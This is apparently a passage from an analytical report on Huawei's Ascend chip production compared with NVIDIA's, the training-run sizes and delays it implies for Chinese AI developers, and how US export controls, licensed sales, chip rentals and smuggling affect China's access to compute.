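Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's dense FP8 rate by the H100's. For the 910C, which lacks FP8, it compares 16-bit rates. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and NVIDIA's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of NVIDIA's, and at most 6% at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Other Chinese designers would add about a quarter to Huawei's total if Huawei has the 80% share of domestic production that Epoch AI assumes.

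Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1/200 of NVIDIA's compute in 2026 and 1/100 in 2028. The gap in 2026 comes mainly from NVIDIA having 73 times as much usable HBM, though it also gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have only 11 times as much HBM but to get nine times as much compute per gigabyte. Huawei's share of memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving models, would be higher, at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

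Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2028.

### Deployed chips and unmet demand

In September 2026, Huawei announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes (TechNode; City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*). If each is a full CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 chips, or about 60% of the 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025. The total would be lower if Huawei's count includes smaller systems.

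Demand is well above supply. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that customers had bought all the available 910Cs. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu, told reporters at the company's September conference that it lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Huawei therefore has no plans for a full expansion abroad.

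The shortage has since worsened. The US tightened its export rules in November, and in early December 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reported that some companies that had recently ordered 950DTs would have to wait until the second half of 2027. Huawei was still testing its 950DT supernodes for training and expected to supply them in volume around the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the Ascend 950 supernodes already in commercial use are probably built mostly from the 950PR.

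The 950DT clusters in operation are small. ServerNews describes one in Shanghai, opened in September, with room for 1,024 chips. But DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Bloomberg's sources said delivery could take more than a year.

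In September, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would use these chips to run models and had no current plans to train on them. Reports about its V5 model followed in November, and *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) says DeepSeek plans to pre-train that model on Ascend 950s.

### From chips to training runs

The formula for effective compute turns these counts into training runs. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilisation, a thousand CloudMatrix systems with 300 petaFLOP/s each would complete

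1,000 × (3 × 10^17) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

in BF16, if nothing failed. With several hundred thousand chips, a cautious range for availability is 60% to 85%, which leaves 4.7 to 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table gives the same calculation for other clusters, using an availability of 80% to 95% for the 50,000-chip cluster and 60% to 85% for the rest.

| Cluster | Peak (dense) | 100 days at 30%, no failures (FLOP) | After failures (FLOP) |
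|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Ascend 910Cs | 39 EFLOP/s, BF16 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.8–1.0 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs | 78 EFLOP/s, BF16 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.2–1.7 × 10^26 |
| The same 160,000 chips in FP8 | 160 EFLOP/s, FP8 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.5–3.5 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 systems | 300 EFLOP/s, BF16 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 4.7–6.6 × 10^26 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 255 EFLOP/s, BF16 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 4.0–5.6 × 10^26 |
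| Atlas 950 SuperCluster in FP8 | 524 EFLOP/s, FP8 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 0.8–1.2 × 10^27 |

There is no sign yet that anyone has built an Atlas 950 SuperCluster. It would need about 524,000 chips, more than all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

The FP8 rows are optimistic because a training run seldom uses as large a share of the FP8 peak as of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek-V3 reached 17% of the FP8 peak. At that rate, the SuperCluster would complete about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP before accounting for failures, only slightly more than in the BF16 row.

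Even 30% of the BF16 peak is uncertain, because Huawei's token counts for Pangu Ultra MoE imply only 14% to 24%. At 15%, every figure in the last two columns would be half as large.

The chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would have a combined BF16 peak of about 855 exaFLOP/s. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could complete about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, before subtracting losses from failures. Adding the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count from 2024 and 2025 would raise this to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

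### Chips with many owners

These totals overstate the training run that any one developer could carry out, because a run needs all its chips at the same time and under one operator's control. The thousand CloudMatrix systems belong to customers in many industries, which 聯合新聞網 lists as internet, telecoms, finance, education, healthcare, transport and manufacturing. A bank using its system to serve models to its staff has little reason to give it up for three months.

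Two developers who pooled their chips would also have to share a model. Every group of chips in a run holds a copy of the weights, so each owner could keep the finished model. Competing companies would find this hard to accept.

If a government ordered the owners to cooperate, the chips would still be in many places, so the owners would probably have to use DiLoCo. Each CloudMatrix has enough memory to train a copy of a model with up to about three trillion parameters, assuming 16 bytes per parameter and not counting activations. But interpolating between the earlier estimates for eight and 10,000 groups suggests that splitting the run among a thousand groups would take roughly four to five times as much compute. The 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP would then achieve only as much as about 1.5 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP in one place, and the owners' own services would stop during the run.

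A single developer's cluster is therefore the better guide to what is possible. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be at one site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger already has roughly the same peak BF16 throughput, about 80 exaFLOP/s by Epoch AI's estimate, but its chips may also have to serve many cloud customers.

### How far behind is that?

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute their largest runs use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth rate implies about 2 × 10^27 FLOP for late 2026. Epoch AI's comparison with internet runs implies up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2025. Another year of fivefold growth would raise that to as much as 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

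A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation would take about 310,000 Blackwell chips at their speed in the NVL72, or 5% of the chips NVIDIA will ship in 2026. It would take about 990,000 Ascend 910Cs, probably more than Huawei has ever made in a year.

Because frontier compute grows at a fairly steady rate, a shortfall in compute can be converted into a delay. If it grows fivefold a year,

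delay in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(5)

so a developer with a tenth of the compute is about 1.4 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 2.9 years behind. The next table compares several runs with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Except for Pangu Ultra, which Huawei completed, these are runs that a cluster could do after failures.

| Run | FLOP | Shortfall | Delay, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 180 times | 3.2 years |
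| DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs, BF16 | 1.2–1.7 × 10^26 | 12–17 times | 1.5–1.7 years |
| The same chips in FP8 | 2.5–3.5 × 10^26 | 6–8 times | 1.1–1.3 years |
| 1,000 CloudMatrix systems | 4.7–6.6 × 10^26 | 3–4 times | 0.7–0.9 years |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster in FP8 | 0.8–1.2 × 10^27 | 1.7–2.5 times | 0.3–0.6 years |

Pangu Ultra is the largest run on Ascend chips with published details, but probably not the largest run on Chinese chips. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that the delivery company Meituan trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, without naming their maker. If those chips were as fast as the 910C and ran for 100 days at 30% utilisation, the run would have used up to 10^26 FLOP, about a twentieth of a frontier run.

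The delays for the planned clusters assume they are running in late 2026. By definition, each year a cluster starts after that adds a year to its delay behind the frontier. If DeepSeek's chips arrive in late 2027, its largest possible run will be 2.1 to 2.7 years behind the frontier at that time. The largest run on a SuperCluster finished then would be 1.3 to 1.6 years behind.

If the largest runs used twice as much compute as assumed here, every delay would be only about five months longer. Slower growth in frontier compute would also lengthen the delays, because the same gap would take more years to cover. At 4.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold shortfall is a delay of 1.6 years. These delays measure only training compute, and a developer with better algorithms could be closer to the frontier in what its models can do.

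Huawei's output is growing more slowly than the compute used in frontier runs. By the production figures above, the combined peak compute of all Ascends made since 2024 slightly more than doubles in 2026. A developer whose cluster grew at that rate would fall about half a year further behind the frontier each year. One developer can grow faster for a while by getting a larger share of the chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do.

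### Recovery by each yardstick

Huawei's approach recovers the largest share of NVIDIA's compute when the comparison is per system, and the smallest when it covers all the chips the two companies make. The table gives Huawei's peak BF16 compute as a share of NVIDIA's for the 2025 systems and their successors. The HBM row uses the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. The last row covers all chips made in 2026 and measures them in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

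| Yardstick | CloudMatrix 384 against GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD against Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Per system | 170% | about 1,400% |
| Per gigabyte of HBM | 46% | 36% |
| Per watt | 43% | 25% |
| Per logic die | 31% | 12% |
| Total output in 2026 | – | 3.8% |

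## Can hardware restrictions bound frontier training compute?

US export rules don't set an absolute limit on the compute Chinese developers can use in a training run, because they can make up for weaker chips with more chips or more time. The rules can delay those runs and reduce China's share of the world's compute, but only to the extent that they limit how many chips Chinese developers can use. Until November 2026, the rules had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent NVIDIA chips in other countries.

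### From link speed to performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first broad US limits on selling AI chips to China. It required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, for chips that met two conditions. The chip's links had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, adding both directions, and its speed had to reach 4,800 on a scale now called total processing performance (TPP):

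TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The calculation uses the dense rate and counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. An H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip is half as fast in BF16 as in 8-bit formats, but each operation has twice as many bits, so speed multiplied by bit length stays the same. The limit of 4,800 equals 300 teraFLOP/s in BF16, slightly less than an A100's speed.

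A chip that fell below either the interconnect threshold or the performance threshold could still be exported to China. NVIDIA cut the H100's scale-up links to 400 gigabytes per second in both directions combined and sold the result as the H800, which kept the H100's full total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The rule therefore lowered utilisation but not peak compute, and DeepSeek's engineers recovered much of the lost utilisation when they trained V3.

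A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls because the bureau had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rule replaced the link-speed criterion with performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

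The bureau explained that it added the density test because buyers could otherwise match the restricted chips by purchasing a larger number of small ones. It also created a lower tier for chips that it thought "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. That tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just below both limits. Its 148 teraFLOP/s in BF16 gives a TPP of 2,368, and its die of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak of one H800, so the second rule reduced training compute per chip far more than the first did. But the H20 kept its fast memory, which made it good for serving models.

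These rules restrict what foreign companies can sell, so Huawei can still design chips that exceed the limit. Its Ascend 910C performs 780 teraFLOP/s in BF16, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, well above the limit. In May 2025, the bureau warned that using Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may discourage foreign buyers, but Chinese customers already want more Ascends than Huawei can make.

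### Memory, tools and foundries

Other rules limit how many chips China can make. The 2022 rule restricted chipmaking tools and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The 2023 changes added equipment for processes below 16 nanometres. In December 2024, the bureau extended the controls to HBM and more chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

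The memory rule covered loose stacks of HBM but not HBM inside a finished chip below the speed limits. Patel and colleagues describe a supply chain in which companies packaged Samsung's HBM with a cheap logic die and shipped it to China. They suspect the packagers used weak solder so buyers could easily remove the memory and put it on AI chips.

Foundries were another gap. Huawei obtained its 2.9 million TSMC dies through Sophgo, which bought about $500 million of wafers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. The rules now presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. In November 2026, the bureau made that harder to prove for chips by Chinese designers,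 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. NVIDIA reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter in which the ban began. At a commonly reported price of about $12,000 per chip, that would be roughly 380,000 chips. Together they would have about the same peak BF16 throughput as 57,000 H200s.

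In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also made it possible to license H200 exports to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers must report link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it. The total TPP of a product shipped to China can be at most half of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment.

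The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved 879,000 H200s and equivalent AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million companies had requested. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. In H100-equivalents, the approved chips roughly equal the entire Ascend output Epoch AI expects for 2026.

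Few of these chips have reached mainland China. A US official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending China's permission to enter, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them.

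The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. NVIDIA may not yet have counted the rest as sales, or the number in Hong Kong may be too high.

A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of today's largest, would take about 780,000 H200s for 100 days at 30% utilisation, before losses from failures. The approved chips could have supported one such run if a single developer had controlled them all. But about ten companies had permission to buy them, and a cluster of 10,000 could complete only about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the same conditions.

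### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies can also train models on chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of the export rules, Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. At the NVL72's power draw, including cooling, three gigawatts could run about 1.2 million Blackwell chips. The Chinese share would be smaller, since American companies use some of the capacity.

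In November 2026, the bureau began restricting this kind of renting. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Data centres that already provide more must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States.

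The bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If NVIDIA earns about $45,000 per Blackwell, including its share of the rack and network, that equals the revenue from 1.0 to 1.4 million chips. Some of the lost sales could be to customers who don't serve China, because the rules also require licences for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

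Smuggling appears to be smaller. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The table compares these routes. We convert chips to H100-equivalents using their FP8 speeds, except for the smuggled chips, which we assume were as fast as an H100.

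| Route | Size | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend production, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
| Approved sales, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 chips | about 900,000 |
| Chips reportedly held in Hong Kong | 600,000 chips | 600,000 |
| Rented foreign chips, one year's purchases | 1.0–1.4 million Blackwells | 2.2–3.1 million |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 140,000 chips (median estimate) | 140,000 |

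Rented chips are the largest item in the table, at roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times Huawei's output for 2026. Estimates that count only chips made in or shipped to China therefore understate what Chinese developers could use before the November rule.

### The argument that restrictions cannot bound training

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones but that clusters could make up for this. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, agreed that month, telling CNBC that AI work divides easily among computers and that China has enough energy to use more of them. Their argument assumes that weak chips can be combined with little loss of performance, that developers can get enough of them, and that China has the power and money to run them.

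The evidence mostly supports the first premise. Huawei reports utilisation above 50% for a dense model on 8,192 chips, and the Shenzhen team reached 34% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if the true figure for Pangu Ultra MoE is as low as 15%, compared with 40% on a good NVIDIA cluster, Huawei would need only 2.7 times as much peak compute to compensate. Supporters of export controls seem to accept the premise too. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that H200s would let Chinese developers match the best US supercomputers at a higher cost, according to The Straits Times' *US set to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China* (2025).

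Chen Daliang, who runs the Shanghai computing provider Suanova, told Cao that many people wrongly think putting enough GPUs together makes a supernode. Using larger clusters to make up for weaker chips is also untested at the relevant scale. No developer has published results for a training run on several hundred thousand Ascends, where failures could take 15% to 40% of the computing time.

The second premise is false for now. Matching today's largest training run would take about 990,000 Ascend 910Cs running for 100 days, and DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips are the most any developer is known to have sought from Huawei. More customers or better software would not change this soon, because the main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

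The third premise is stronger on power than on money. All the Ascends made in 2026 would use about 0.25% of China's electricity, although a developer who wanted two gigawatts at one site would have to arrange the connection years ahead. Money is a greater obstacle for a private company. A data centre with 990,000 Ascend 910Cs would cost about $55 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per megawatt at Huawei's Horinger site. In 2025, Alibaba announced plans to spend about $53 billion over three years on all its AI and cloud infrastructure.

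Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. This supports the third premise at DeepSeek's scale at the time, but it contradicts the second.

Ren's and Huang's argument therefore holds for limits on each chip's performance, but it doesn't show that a developer can get around a shortage of chips. The argument could become stronger later this decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Together, those chips could complete 3 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, 15 to 23 times the compute of the largest training runs of late 2026.

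### The argument that limits on quantity hold

Supporters of export controls reply that the number of chips matters more than their individual speed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued that Huawei's total output is falling further behind NVIDIA's. Epoch AI's production estimates support his claim in the near term. This argument also has three premises: engineering cannot replace missing chips, restrictions can keep the number of chips low, and Chinese production will not catch up.

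Even perfect links and software could do little more than triple the useful work of a cluster at 30% utilisation, which is too little to close the gap between Huawei and NVIDIA, whose total output is about 26 times larger. Better algorithms can reduce the compute a given model needs, but developers with more chips can use those algorithms too, once they learn about them.

The record on the second premise is mixed. Most of Huawei's chips used the foreign dies and memory described earlier until at least 2025, and renting gave Chinese developers access to more compute than Huawei could make. The US government also approved enough H200s and equivalent chips to roughly double the new domestic supply for 2026. Restrictions on HBM seem to have worked better, since Huawei now makes far more of the 950PR, which needs no HBM, than of the version meant for training.

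In late 2026, the main limit on China's supply of H200s was Beijing's decision to hold back large-scale imports. McGuire had expected Chinese companies to accept the chip because it was better than any made in China. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies had warned that Beijing might refuse it, out of concern about hidden access to the chips and dependence on the United States. The low number of H200s in China is poor evidence that US limits on quantity work, because a change in Chinese policy could have released hundreds of thousands of them.

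Patel and colleagues agree with parts of both arguments. They think China is constrained by silicon rather than power, but warn that SMIC could greatly expand production unless the United States and its allies control HBM, chipmaking tools, maintenance and chemicals such as photoresist. On this view, limits on quantity can work only if they cover the whole supply chain.

Huang objected mainly to the third premise, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. US officials made a similar case for allowing the H200. The short-term effect on Huawei's output is probably small, because the company already has more orders than it can fill. Over several years, however, secure demand could fund new factories and lead more developers to write software for Ascend chips. Restrictions could therefore mean fewer chips in 2027 but more in the 2030s. No published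 estimate cited here separates the two effects.

Whether Chinese production catches up also depends on how fast frontier runs grow. If they grew 4.2-fold a year from 2 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, they would reach about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2030. That is at least 13 times what all of Huawei's 2030 chips could do in the optimistic case. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 prices. If costs slow the growth of frontier runs, Chinese developers could catch up even with a much smaller supply of chips.

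### Capping how many chips can be linked

Some proposals would allow the sale of powerful chips but prevent buyers from combining too many of them. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, suggested "fixed sets", in which each chip could communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of chips and much more slowly with any others. A university could then buy a small, fast cluster, but a developer could not join thousands of such clusters for ordinary training.

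The H800 shows why making links somewhat slower is not enough. A cap on link speed would have to prevent efficient training altogether, and low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make this much harder. In simulations, separate groups of chips could train a 100-billion-parameter model together over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. A fixed set of chips would therefore need outside links slower than that, or would have to be too small to hold a useful model.

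The size of the set matters because it limits how large a model the set can hold. At 16 bytes per parameter, and not counting activations, eight H200s can hold a model of about 70 billion parameters for training. A set of 256 could hold more than two trillion, enough for a frontier model, so DiLoCo could join many such sets. Small sets would limit the size of the model, at least without frequent traffic between them, but they would also make it harder to serve large models. The restriction would not apply to Huawei's own chips.

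US rules already limit the size of a computer. Since 2022, sellers have needed a licence to supply parts for a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2023 rule that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not count as a supercomputer. The definition would therefore not cover a DiLoCo training run spread across cities.

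Such a limit is also hard to enforce. One public commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that the operator of a small installation could quietly add parts until it passed the threshold. The bureau replied that it expects sellers to follow up on warning signs, not to get a signed statement from every computer user in China.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips uses a better definition for this purpose. It adds up the compute of linked data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sites can count as linked through a digital connection alone if they operate as one system, for example by pooling resources, spreading work across sites or keeping copies of the same data. A DiLoCo run seems to fit this description, because its sites share a training job and regularly load the same weights.

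Suppose that developers treated the threshold of 12 million TPP as a cap on each site. With H100s, that is about 0.75 exaFLOP/s in BF16, enough for

(0.75 × 10^18) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

in 100 days, a little over half the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. A developer who secretly split a run among many unrelated providers could go further. Using the earlier estimates of the penalty for splitting, it would take roughly 130 to 180 sites to get the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP in one place. Matching a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take roughly 5,500 to 9,000.

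These numbers are rough because the penalty comes from experiments with at most eight groups. They suggest a cap on cluster size would still be useful against the largest runs, since hiding thousands of rented sites would be difficult. It would be much less reliable against runs a twentieth of that size, because each provider would see only its own part of the job and a few gigabits per second of traffic would not stand out in a data centre.

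### A ceiling, a delay or a smaller share

Chip restrictions do not set an absolute ceiling on the size of a training run, because a developer can run the same chips for longer. After allowing for failures, DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 3.2 to 4.6 years to complete a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16. That is possible in principle, but if frontier runs grew fivefold a year, they would be more than a hundred times larger by the time this one finished.

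Restrictions can create a delay, which would be between one and three years for DeepSeek's planned cluster. Doubling a developer's compute shortens the delay by only about five months. If the 879,000 approved chips had all arrived, they would have roughly doubled the new supply inside China in 2026. That would have shortened the delay by about five months if every developer had received a proportional share. A delay keeps growing only if restrictions slow the growth of a developer's compute year after year.

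A smaller share of world compute can matter even when the delay is short. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, the chips that NVIDIA ships in 2026 could complete nearly 30 runs of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, while Huawei's could complete about one. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so the country with the smaller supply has to divert a larger share of its chips from those uses for each large run.

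In a 2025 commentary, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, expected Chinese models to match American ones for a time, but thought that the larger American supply of compute would still be an advantage in deploying AI widely. Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and put much of it into research on the next generation, whereas his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

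The H200 rule is also meant to limit China's share of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule's conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. However, the rule caps shipments of each product to China at half of that product's US shipments, and the cap doesn't count chips that China makes or rents. The cap also rises with US sales, so it sets no fixed limit on how much compute a Chinese developer can eventually use.
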